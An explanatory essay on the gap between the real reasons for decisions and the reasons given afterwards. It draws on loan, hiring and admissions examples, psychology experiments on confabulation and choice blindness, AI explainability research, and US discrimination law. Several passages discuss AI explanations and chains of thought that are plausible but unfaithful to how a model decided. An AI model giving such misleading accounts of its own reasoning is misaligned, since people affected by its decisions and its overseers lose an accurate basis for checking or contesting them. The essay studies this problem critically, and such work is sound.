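# Explanations that are trusted but cannot be verified: after-the-fact justification by people and machines

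## What separates a real reason from a justification?

People and organisations often have to explain the decisions they make about others, as when a bank refuses a loan or a court passes a sentence. The explanation usually comes after the decision, and the person who receives it can seldom inspect the process behind it. It may leave out what produced the decision, because whoever gave it lied, made an honest mistake, or shortened a complicated story. AI systems raise the same problem in a new form. Many are too complex for anyone to follow, so their operators use a second program to produce an explanation, or ask the system itself for one. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have worked on parts of this problem, mostly using different terms.

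Suppose a bank refuses a 67-year-old woman a loan that it would have given her at 40 with the same file. Her age made the difference, but the bank's letter cites her short credit history. Her credit history really is short, because she has paid cash for most of her life.

A letter like this can come about in several ways. Suppose a loan officer rejected the applicant because he thought she was too old. He knew he could not write that down, so he searched her file for a respectable reason. He is lying, and his stated reason is a pretext, a reason offered to hide the real one. Now suppose a different officer handles forty applications a week and writes her letters on Fridays. On Tuesday she rejected the application because of the applicant's age. On Friday she opens the file, sees the short credit history, and honestly believes that was her reason. This is a confabulation, a false account of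 one's own reasons given in good faith. Or suppose a computer model scored the application, and the applicant's age brought the score below the bank's cut-off. A separate program, which the bank bought to explain the model's scores, listed credit history as the main factor. A clerk who had no part in the decision copied that into the letter in good faith.

Regulation B, the US federal rule on credit discrimination, prohibits lenders from discriminating by age. But the underlying statute permits them to consider age in certain credit scoring systems, according to the official commentary of the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. This example assumes that the bank used age in a way the law forbids, though the letter would misdescribe the decision even if the use of age were lawful.

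A real reason is a factor that helped produce the decision, whether or not it is a good one. In every version of the story, the real reason is age. The stated reason is the one the decision-maker gives, which here is credit history. A justification is an argument that the decision was right or at least permissible, and it can hold up even if nobody had it in mind at the time. A prudent lender might well refuse people with short credit histories, and if so, this refusal has a justification. But the bank regularly lends to younger people with short credit histories.

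Philosophers of action draw a related distinction between normative and motivating reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) follows T. M. Scanlon in defining a normative reason as "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way. A motivating reason is a reason for which someone acts. The same fact can be both. For example, a finance minister has a reason to tax sugary drinks if the tax will reduce child obesity, and that may also be why she introduces it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband owns a low-sugar drinks company. Reducing child obesity would be just as good a reason for the tax, but it would not be why she acted. The entry quotes Jonathan Dancy for an influential view that the two labels are for answering different questions about a reason (did it move the agent, and was it a good one?) more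 than for naming different sorts of thing.

In the loan example, the letter is accurate about the applicant and may even contain a decent normative reason for refusing her, but it is false as an account of the decision. Nobody can discover this by looking at her credit file.

The encyclopedia also mentions reasons that explain an action without favouring it or having motivated the agent. If the applicant's age affected the forgetful officer without her ever weighing it, it fits poorly under "motivating reason", which means a consideration the agent acted on. "Real reason" therefore has to be wider than "motivating reason", and wider still to cover a computer model, which has no point of view from which to weigh anything.

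The real reason matters to the applicant because, if she believes the letter, she may spend three years building up a credit record and apply again at 70. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) give the example of two navy pilots flying one behind the other. The front pilot slows down and could cite any of several good reasons, such as thick cloud, something noteworthy on the ground, or too wide a gap between the planes. The pilot behind needs to know which reason the front pilot acted on, so that he can predict when it will happen again. If he is given a different reason, even an acceptable one, the planes could crash.

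### "Insincere-by-design"

Babic and Cohen's target is the computer version of the story, and describing it requires a few terms. A model is a formula or program that turns information about a case into an output such as a score. Developers usually fit it to past cases. Each item of information it uses, such as income, age or length of credit history, is called a feature. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot see or follow. Some models are black boxes because they are so large. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) note in *Justifiability and AI* that others are black boxes only because their developers claim them as trade secrets. A language model is a model that produces text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning before the answer, and researchers call that text the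 chain of thought. It reads like a record of the model's reasons but may not be one.

The program that explained the loan score is a post-hoc tool, which fits a simple model to the black box's outputs after the fact and presents that model as the explanation. Babic and Cohen call such tools "insincere-by-design". Their main illustration is an invented law school that admits students on two numbers, their undergraduate grade average and their score on the LSAT, the law school admission test. They made up data for 150 applicants and fitted a straight-line rule, which misclassified nine of them, and a small neural network, which misclassified six. The network's boundary between admitted and rejected students is a curve, so no simple sum of the two numbers describes it. To explain a rejection, the school draws a straight line that runs close to the curve near that applicant and reports the line.

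For applicants with an LSAT score around 165 and a grade average of 3.6, the line and the curve almost always give the same result. At a score of 175 they differ. A student who trusted the line would think a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, but the network requires at least 3.4. The school could draw a better line just for her, but students who compared their letters would then find that the school had given them different rules. Babic and Cohen plot two such lines for two students, and neither line predicts the network's decision for both.

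They compare the tool to a court clerk. A judge denies a defendant parole, and the defendant asks the clerk why. The clerk does not know, so he looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the defendant that the missing diploma was the reason. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, that pattern would have fitted just as well. A person would reject the T-shirt explanation because they know something about how judges think, but the fitting procedure includes no such knowledge and so cannot distinguish a cause from a coincidence.

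Is "insincere" the right word for this? In its ordinary sense insincerity is a gap between what people say and what they believe. The lying officer has that gap. The forgetful officer does not, and software has no beliefs for its output to depart from. Babic and Cohen concede as much in a footnote: they use the word because it seems idiomatic, and they ascribe no personhood or choice to the algorithm. With Savulescu they later added that their criticism does not depend on attributing intentions to machines. (The 2023 article is not quite at ease with this, since near its end it adopts the view that algorithms can be fit objects of resentment.)

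Post-hoc explanation tools match the black box's outputs, but that does not establish that they capture what caused those outputs. Nicholson Price, who reviewed the article in 2025 for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, argues that this gap exists by definition. People want a post-hoc explanation because the system is too complicated to understand, so an explanation they can understand cannot be a full account of it. He extends the worry to chatbots, since users can ask one why it gave an answer but can't necessarily trust the reply.

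This is a sound description of a simplification, and simplifications can be honest. Babic and Cohen themselves draft a truthful reply for a law school, which says that a linear approximation suggests roughly this formula, and that the formula is "our best simplifying guess" rather than the one the school used. The reply relies on the same tool and the same line as before, but it deceives no one. Giving different applicants different lines doesn't prove insincerity either, because a curve has different slopes at different points. The problem arises when somebody passes the line off as the rule. In the loan case, the bank does this if its staff know that the explaining program only approximates the model and still write "we refused you because". If they don't know, they are closer to the officer who misremembers. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also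 places responsibility on the explainer. It treats persuasiveness as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation, and concludes that pursuing it in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

Lies, sincere errors and simplifications are different, and a simplification is not always a fault. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, point out that a full specification of a model and its training data might count as a complete explanation, but no reader could take it in. Anything readable is therefore only approximately correct, and the same output can almost always be explained in many different ways. A letter that lists two factors out of thirty is a simplification of this kind. It becomes a fault when it omits what the reader needed to know, which for this applicant is the role of her age. The CFPB's commentary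 allows lenders to be brief. They need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the agency doubts that more than four reasons would help her. But the reasons they give must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored".

Babic and Cohen would hold machines to a stricter standard than judges. A judge may be unable to know what moved her, so nobody can fairly demand that she disclose it. A designer can often choose a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree, so that the real reasons for its decisions can be inspected. This argument applies only to simple models. By 2026 Babic and colleagues were writing that the motivating reasons are not accessible in models of images, genetic data or health records, and proposing that such decisions be judged by their justification.

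### Faithful, plausible, checkable

Computer scientists use the word "faithfulness", which is less loaded than "sincerity". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to humans. Both terms also apply fairly well to people. In all three versions of the loan case, the letter is plausible but not faithful.

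An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful to the model's reasoning. A developer can train a text generator on explanations that people wrote, and it will produce explanations that people find natural, but they may not reflect anything in the model. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

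Testing whether people make better decisions with an explanation cannot show whether it gives the model's real reason. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary tool that highlights random content words in the text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they rely on the model at the right moments and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights show how the model reached its output. Asking people to judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it also fails, because anyone able to do so would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also regard the claim that a model is inherently interpretable as one that needs verifying like any other. This caution applies to Babic and Cohen's preferred alternative, although a two-number admissions formula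 leaves little room for doubt.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the model, so the two will differ on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or range of cases. By that standard, the law school's straight line is adequate at an LSAT score of 165 but misleading at 175.

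Neither property determines whether anyone can verify an explanation. An explanation can be entirely faithful and still leave its reader unable to tell that it is. Verifiability depends on who wants to check, what access they have and how much time, effort or money the check would take. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that the check must be able to refute the explanation, because otherwise it would approve almost anything. The obvious check for the loan applicant does not meet this condition. She can order her credit report and confirm that her history is short, but it would be short whether or not the bank's letter was honest.

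The applicant needs a comparison, ideally the same application with a different age. The bank can easily make one by changing only the age in the model's input and reading off the new score. A regulator with access to the model could do the same, but the applicant has to hope that other applicants will show her their letters. Babic and Cohen's rejected students discredit the law school's explanation by comparing notes in this way, but Babic and Cohen acknowledge that many people affected by an algorithm won't have a ready chance to do so. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a test that expects similar explanations for similar cases. A critic can use a few well-chosen cases to disprove faithfulness, while a defender would have to check a very large number of examples, or even every possible input, to prove it.

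Nobody can rerun a human loan officer's decision with one fact changed, but an investigator can look for notes and emails, or for a pattern across many files. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who cites a lack of remorse to justify harsher sentences for Black defendants but never for white ones. Each sentence has an acceptable stated reason, so the bias is visible only across many cases. The lying loan officer knows the truth and might admit it under questioning, but an officer who misremembers can't, even if she wants to help.

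## Do people know why they decided?

The loan officer who misremembers her reason is a made-up example, but psychologists have studied people in her position since at least the 1970s. They usually influence a decision in a way they can measure, then ask the person why she made it. If she leaves out the influence, or credits something that made no difference, her stated reason doesn't match the real one.

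In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed the existing evidence and added several small studies of their own. They proposed that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked for a reason, people consult a general theory of what tends to cause what and name a plausible cause. They may still name the real one, especially when it was conspicuous and is the kind of thing people expect to matter, but an outsider with the same theory could have made the same guess.

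Nisbett and Wilson drew part of their evidence from research on bystanders. Bibb Latané and John Darley had found that the more witnesses there are, the less likely any one of them is to help a stranger in distress. They asked their participants in every way they could think of whether the other witnesses had influenced them, and the participants kept saying no. People who only heard a description of the experiments predicted that extra witnesses would make no difference. Nisbett and Wilson treated this kind of agreement as a sign that both groups were relying on the same theory, which in this case was wrong.

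### Stockings, detergent and a disliked teacher

Nisbett and Wilson found their most famous result by accident, when they tried to influence shoppers' judgements through the smell of garments and noticed an effect of position instead. In what was presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. In another survey, 378 people judging four different nightgowns also tended to favour those on the right.

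In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to influence a later answer. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make a student more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

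When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that this was real awareness. For each target word, they estimated how many students the word-pair cue had influenced by subtracting the number who gave that word without the cue from the number who gave it with the cue. They then compared this estimate with the number of students who reported an influence, which ranged from zero for some words to 244% of the estimate for at least one.

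People also got the direction of influence wrong. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who was warm in one version and cold and intolerant in the other. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version rated them attractive, and most who saw the cold version rated them irritating. The students who saw the cold version denied that disliking him had affected these ratings, and claimed that these traits had made them dislike him.

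Participants sometimes said they had been influenced by something that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the extract, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. In a study of 90 students watching a documentary, the noise of a power saw in the hall made no measurable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it thought it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

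If Nisbett and Wilson were right, the forgetful loan officer's mistake is easy to explain. A short credit history is a plausible reason for refusing a loan, so her theory of how lenders think would suggest it. The theory could suggest age only if she already believed that age influences her. The officer and the applicant may both find the letter convincing because they share this theory.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits to their evidence. They had deliberately chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. They conceded that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, which would be lying rather than confabulating. They also accepted that a participant could be right to say that something else had mattered more than the factor under study.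 A student may well have said "Tide" mainly because her mother used it, even if the word pair also made that answer more likely.

A 1981 critique, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argues that the review of earlier research was selective and that the new data do not hold up when analyzed for demand characteristics, the cues participants use to work out what an experimenter wants to hear. It also objects to treating a match between participants' and observers' answers as evidence that participants lack access to their own minds. If both groups give the same correct answer, the match does not show whether the participants remembered the cause or guessed it.

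Ben Newell and David Shanks made a different criticism in a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences, arguing that many experimenters had used inadequate measures of awareness. A good measure has to be sensitive enough to pick up whatever people know, be taken soon after the decision, and cover what actually drove the choice. The stocking study may fail on the last point. Suppose shoppers inspect the pairs from left to right and, finding no difference, choose the last pair they looked at. Position then affects the choice only by determining which pair comes last. A shopper who says she was comparing quality has correctly described what she was doing, but the interviewer has asked about position, which is a less direct cause of her choice.

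*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar objection. It argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself, and mistake reasoning or recollection after the event for introspection. On this view, the stocking study gives no reason to distrust introspection about how a decision unfolded.

This is a fair defence of introspection, but a weaker defence of the reasons people give. People who ask for a reason, like the loan applicant, usually want to know what would have changed the decision. Many of the shoppers would have chosen differently if the stockings had been in a different order, and might also have done so if the stockings on the left had been better, but they thought only of the second possibility.

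### Defending a choice they had not made

Most of these experiments can only show that a group was wrong. On average, half of the students who gave the expected answer after a word cue would have given it without one, and nobody can tell which students those are. An experimenter has to know the real reason for an individual's choice to show that the individual's explanation is false.

To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The left half controls speech in most people, and each half receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the speaking left half of a patient known as P.S., and a snow scene to only his right half. When he pointed to related pictures, his right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand,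 which the right half of the brain controls, chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The shovel went with the snow, which the speaking half of P.S.'s brain had not seen. He was apparently not lying, and he didn't say that he had no idea. Gazzaniga later called the left-brain process that he thought produced such accounts "the interpreter". The case is a clear example of confabulation, but few people have had this surgery, and they had severe epilepsy before it. The surgery had also cut off the speaking half from the information it needed. Healthy people may confabulate too, but this case cannot show how often.

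The clearest evidence from healthy people comes from a card trick. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because the article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research but no experimental programme was continuing its work. They tried to fill this gap with their experiments.

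In the first of these studies to be published, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, participants pointed to the face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On three trials, he used a hidden second card to hand them the rejected face instead, and asked for their reasons as if they had chosen it.

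Participants detected only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including every swap they claimed in a later interview to have noticed raised the total to no more than 26%. Participants who could look for as long as they liked noticed more swaps than those who had two or five seconds. Making the two faces less alike did not increase detection. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

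They then compared the reasons people gave for their real choices with those they gave after the chosen photograph had been swapped for another. Independent raters, who did not know which were which, scored the statements for emotion, detail and certainty and found no difference. The two sets were also similar in length, in the amount of laughter, and in how often people had no reason to offer. Some of the stated reasons could not have been the real ones, as when a participant who had chosen a blonde woman said he liked her dark hair. Others fit the original choice instead, as when a participant holding a photograph of a solemn face said she had chosen it because the woman smiled. Many statements were too general to assign to either face.

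After a swap, people gave false reasons that sounded just like their ordinary ones. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, on which confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting needs proof, but the result doesn't require it. A person might recall her real reason in the ordinary case and make one up only when the photograph in her hand doesn't match her memory, and the two answers could still sound alike. The comparison does show that a listener can't use confidence or detail to sort true reasons from false ones, which is a problem for the loan applicant, who has only the letter to go on.

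The question Newell and Shanks asked of other research, whether the test of awareness was strict enough, has also been asked of this experiment. Johansson and colleagues had raised it themselves. They relied mainly on participants to report the swaps unprompted, and they accepted that a forced choice after each trial, such as asking whether this was the face the participant had picked, would probably have detected more of them. They defended the looser test because people in ordinary conversation seldom have reason to suspect a trick. They had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps at once if they had been told to look for them.

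Choosing between strangers' faces also has no consequences, and participants had no reason to remember their choices. But the effect occurs with other materials too. In three earlier computer versions, with 18 to 22 participants each, people detected 19% of swaps between abstract patterns, 32% between women's faces and 37% between men's faces. In the last of these, the researchers tracked eye movements and confirmed that people had looked at the pictures both before and after choosing. The same research group later swapped samples of jam and tea, and tasters noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

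People are also poor judges of their own reliability. Of the participants who noticed none of the face swaps, 84% said they would have noticed such a trick. The psychologist Emily Pronin uses the term "introspection illusion" for the broader tendency to trust one's own introspection too much, even while doubting other people's. Someone who looks inward for a prejudice and finds nothing may sincerely conclude that she has none, even if a prejudice influenced her without her noticing.

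### Choosing the candidate, then the criteria

In the experiments so far, the real reason was usually trivial, and the participants had little motive to hide it. In hiring, by contrast, an employer who prefers a man may want to hide this from others or from himself, and most candidates have some strength that could serve as an excuse. Psychologists call this rationalisation, which means constructing an explanation after the fact to make a decision look well founded, whether or not the person knows he is doing it.

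*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six experiments on hiring and college admissions, some about gender and others about race. Suppose a man and a woman apply for a job, and one has more education while the other has more experience. There is no fixed rule for weighing education against experience, so an employer who prefers the man can decide that the job requires whichever he has more of. Norton and colleagues found that people inflated the value of their preferred candidate's qualifications in this way. They argue that this lets people judge by race or gender while appearing unbiased to themselves and others.

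Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen reported the same pattern in 2005. Their participants considered male and female applicants for police chief, some with street experience and others with formal education. Participants shifted their view of what the job required to match the credentials the man happened to have, though they did not see the men and women as having different strengths. In a further experiment, discrimination disappeared among participants who committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

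Committing to criteria in advance changed the participants' choices, which suggests that many people needed a respectable reason before they would act on a preference for men. If they had simply preferred men and then made up a reason, the commitment would have changed their explanations but might have left their choices alone. The remedy only affects how people weigh qualifications, though. They can still set criteria that favour men in general, and someone determined to discriminate can misjudge whether an applicant meets them.

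Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination*, had each employer make several decisions, because a single decision can't show that an employer has shifted the criteria. They gave 80 people a logic task, which represented the job, and two other tests, one of general knowledge and one of word search. The top 30% on each test earned a certificate. A further 240 people then acted as employers and chose between pairs of candidates, seeing only each candidate's gender and certificates. They earned money if they hired the candidate who had done better at logic. An employer with no preference could accept ten cents to give up the choice, and one of the two candidates was then hired at random.

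An employer who picks a man with the knowledge certificate over a woman with the word-search certificate may just think that knowledge matters more. The experimenters also showed him a pair with the certificates reversed. If he picks the man again, his view of the certificates can't explain both choices. To test for hidden bias, they compared these decisions with others in which the man and woman had the same certificates, so that preferring either one plainly showed a gender preference.

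Employers hired the man 57% of the time when the candidates were equally qualified and 58% of the time when they had different certificates. Although these averages were almost the same, some employers favoured women when the candidates were equal and men when different certificates gave them an excuse. Barron and colleagues estimate that between 4% and 8% of all the employers discriminated against women only when they had such an excuse. About a quarter did so openly. Women had done no worse than men at the logic task.

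The study found some concealed discrimination, but open discrimination was far more common in this setting. The experimenters relied only on employers' choices, not their stated reasons, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the employers were protecting their image in their own eyes or in other people's. An employer who uses a pretext and one who deceives himself can make the same choices. A court faces the same difficulty when it has to decide whether an employer's stated reason was a pretext.

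Research on moral judgement appears to show an extreme case of people deciding first and explaining later. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told people a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using contraception, and come to no harm. Most people condemned them, often citing harms that the story had ruled out. When the interviewer pointed this out, some said they couldn't explain their view but still held it. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. Edward Royzman and colleagues disputed it in 2015. They found that many participants did not believe the story's assurances that nothing bad would follow, or thought incest wrong whatever its consequences. These participants had reasons, and looked dumbfounded only because the interviewer did not accept them. When Royzman's team excluded these participants, very little dumbfounding remained.

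Fiery Cushman argued in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that rationalising can benefit people, and called it a useful fiction. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or social custom, which may carry sound information about what works. People can't reason with this information until it is in the form of beliefs and aims, and rationalising can put it in that form. Suppose someone has always avoided a certain kind of mushroom because her family did. When she asks herself why, she concludes that she avoids them because they are dangerous. That was not her reason, since she never weighed the danger. But the mushrooms may in fact be dangerous, and she can now warn a visitor or look out for similar species.

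In a reply published with his article, Kyle Stanford and colleagues objected that rationalisation sometimes helps people by making their beliefs less accurate. They think its main benefit is social, because someone who acts on the reasons she has given is easier for others to predict and so makes a better partner. On either account, rationalising is useful to the person who does it, but that doesn't make her explanation a true record of the decision.

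Cushman's argument also depends on where the behaviour came from. The belief drawn from a habit may well be sound if the habit reflects generations of experience with mushrooms, but if it reflects prejudice against older borrowers, the belief will be a mistake that now has an argument to support it. The forgetful loan officer might come to believe that short credit histories are a serious risk and start refusing younger applicants for that reason too. Her letters would then become more accurate, even though the lending policy they described began as a misremembered excuse.

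### How accurate are ordinary reports?

To test how well people report the ordinary considerations behind their choices, researchers can have someone make many choices between options that vary in known ways, work out from those choices how much each factor counted, and then ask the person how much each one counted. They call the first set of figures revealed weights and the second stated weights. Researchers learn little about these ordinary considerations by introducing an unusual influence and checking whether people overlook it.

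Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, did this for choices between schools. In their first study, 191 people each made 14 choices, picking one of three imaginary high schools each time. The schools varied on seven features, such as graduation rate and average test score. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each participant valued each level of each feature. A feature's revealed weight was the gap in value between its best and worst levels, as a percentage of the sum of these gaps across all seven features. Participants then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each feature.

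Even if people knew their weights perfectly, their stated and revealed weights would not match exactly, because 14 choices give only a rough estimate. Cash and Oppenheimer therefore simulated respondents who followed the participants' stated weights exactly. The average correlation between stated and revealed weights was 0.79 for the simulated respondents and 0.52 for the real participants, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. In a sample of 202 parents of teenagers it was 0.54, so having a child of the right age gave people no clear advantage. Across all four studies, the averages for real participants ranged from 0.34 to 0.54.

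These scores are well above zero, though not good. Cash and Oppenheimer also calculated that participants would have chosen a different school 16% to 21% of the time if they had followed their stated weights instead of their revealed ones. They consider this a serious weakness for school-choice policies, which assume that parents know what they want. But the same figure is fairly encouraging about the value of stated reasons, since the stated weights led to the same school in roughly four out of five choices.

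Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, reached a more favourable conclusion about people's self-knowledge. They recruited about 300 people for each study, and each person made 100 choices, either between imaginary homes to rent or between real films. Each option had nine features. The researchers also allowed for different ways of deciding. Some people weigh every feature, while others take a short cut, such as choosing on a single feature or counting the features on which one option is better. Only 40% of participants weighed every feature, though much of the earlier research had assumed that everybody did.

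The weights people said they gave to features and the weights their choices revealed had an average correlation of 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the home studies had based their decision on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. People were worse at naming their method, which between 35% and 47% identified correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Before releasing the results, the team asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

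Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people explain themselves as an outsider would. They showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurately describing how the participant had decided. The observers did quite well, but the participants' correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, although nobody had paid them for accuracy. So people seem to know something about their own decisions that they can't have got from watching themselves choose or from common knowledge about homes and films. Morris and colleagues think this is probably introspection, but they can't exclude other private knowledge, such as a memory of having hated a small flat.

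The two teams' correlations are not directly comparable. For each feature, Cash and Oppenheimer tested whether people who claimed to give it more weight than others did actually gave it more. Morris and colleagues instead tested whether the weights each person reported for her nine features were in roughly the right proportions. A person can do well on the second test partly by knowing what matters to nearly everyone, which is why the comparison with observers is important. Morris and colleagues also had far more choices to analyze, and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing.

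Their task also favoured accurate reports in other ways. The features appeared in a neat table, the participants reported on them straight after choosing, and few people would be embarrassed to admit that they cared about the size of a kitchen. Morris and colleagues suggest that people may be less accurate about social decisions, where they could have a motive not to know or admit their own biases. A loan officer reads applications in much the same format and might describe well how she weighs income against debt, but her account of how she weighs age deserves less trust, particularly if she gives it three days later.

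## How does the law test a stated reason?

Courts often have to determine why an employer, prosecutor or official made a decision. They can't rely on how convincing the explanation sounds, because people defend choices they never made as fluently as their real ones. American courts have procedures for making the decision-maker commit to a reason and then checking it against evidence that doesn't depend on that person's word. These procedures work well only when such evidence exists.

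### An employer's reason

Percy Green, a black mechanic, lost his job at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in 1964, during general layoffs. He thought the real reason was his race, and in protest he and other activists stalled their cars on the roads to the company's St. Louis plant during the morning rush. The next summer, Green applied when the company advertised for mechanics. It turned him down, citing the stall-in and a later protest at which someone had chained shut the front door of a building with company staff inside.

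McDonnell Douglas said it refused to rehire Percy Green, a Black mechanic, because he had taken part in illegal protests against the company. Most employers would consider this a good reason not to hire someone, but it might not have been the company's real reason. The U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) set out a procedure for finding out. The applicant must first show that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied for an open job and was qualified for it, that the employer rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications. Lawyers call this a prima facie case. It rules out the most common innocent explanations, such as the lack of a vacancy. The employer must then produce evidence of a legitimate reason, but doesn't have to persuade the court that the reason is true. The applicant can then try to show that it is a pretext. The Court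 suggested that Green look for white workers who had done something similar and whom the company had kept or hired anyway. He lost when the case went back to the trial court.

Making the employer state a reason gives the employee something definite to disprove, but disproving it may not win the case. Melvin Hicks, a black shift commander at a Missouri halfway house, lost his job in 1984 after new managers had disciplined him several times. The trial judge rejected the reasons they gave. Hicks was the only supervisor they had punished for his subordinates' violations, they had treated colleagues who did worse more leniently, and one of them had provoked the quarrel that led to his dismissal. The judge still ruled against Hicks, who had proved a "crusade to terminate him" but had not proved that the motive was racial rather than personal. The managers had not offered personal dislike as their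 reason. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the judge's approach by five votes to four, holding that a court that disbelieves an employer's reason may infer discrimination but doesn't have to.

The majority was right that proving a stated reason false doesn't identify the real one. But the dissenters pointed out that an employee might now have to disprove any innocent reason a judge could find in the evidence, including reasons the employer never gave.

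The dissenters also repeatedly described employers like this one as liars. Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that a company usually has to rely on an employee's account of his own state of mind. He added that the company may do so in good faith, and that a judge's disbelief doesn't prove the employee lied.

Courts have not treated sincere errors consistently. The federal appeals court in Chicago has defined pretext as a lie, not a mistake. It was mainly thinking of employers who are wrong about the employee, for instance about whether he stole, but its definition would also seem to clear a manager who is wrong about her own reasons. In 1999, the appeals court in Boston held instead that an employer who marks someone down because of race breaks the law even if the bias was unconscious. Someone like the loan officer who forgot that age had decided the case would break the law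 only under the Boston approach.

The test itself is now disputed. In *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the test must be equally demanding for everyone, so a straight woman who said her employer had favoured gay colleagues did not need extra evidence to pass its first step. But the Court assumed, without deciding, that judges may use the test at summary judgment, when they can end a case before trial because there is no real dispute about the facts. This is now the test's main use. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in a separate opinion that the test makes employees prove facts at this stage, when they should only have to show that those facts are open to dispute.

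A recent case shows how the test favours whoever holds the records. Procter & Gamble dismissed Brandon Holloway in 2022, after internal audits, for bypassing its procurement department to deal directly with suppliers and for charging about $215 of personal spending to a company credit card. He said the company had treated colleagues of another race more leniently, but conceded that this was based on "how I feel" and how others felt. He had not used discovery, the procedure for demanding documents and testimony from the other side, to investigate the claim. In *Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company* (2026), the Fifth Circuit upheld summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, for the company. Two of the three judges added that the test was wrong but that precedent bound them to apply it. On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined two requests to reconsider the test. It is still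 the main test at summary judgment, according to the National Law Review's *Debate Over McDonnell Douglas Burden-Shifting Framework Continues* (2026).

### A prosecutor's reason

In American jury selection, each side can use a limited number of peremptory strikes to reject potential jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using these strikes on the basis of race, so a prosecutor may now have to explain one. The defence first points to signs that race played a part, and the prosecutor then gives a race-neutral reason. The defence can argue that this was not the actual reason, and the judge decides whether it was.

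A prosecutor can easily think of a race-neutral reason for striking a juror. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), the prosecutor said he had struck a man from the jury for his long hair and beard, and the Supreme Court held that the reason need not even be plausible when the prosecutor first offers it. The judge considers whether it is believable only later, when deciding whether it was the real reason.

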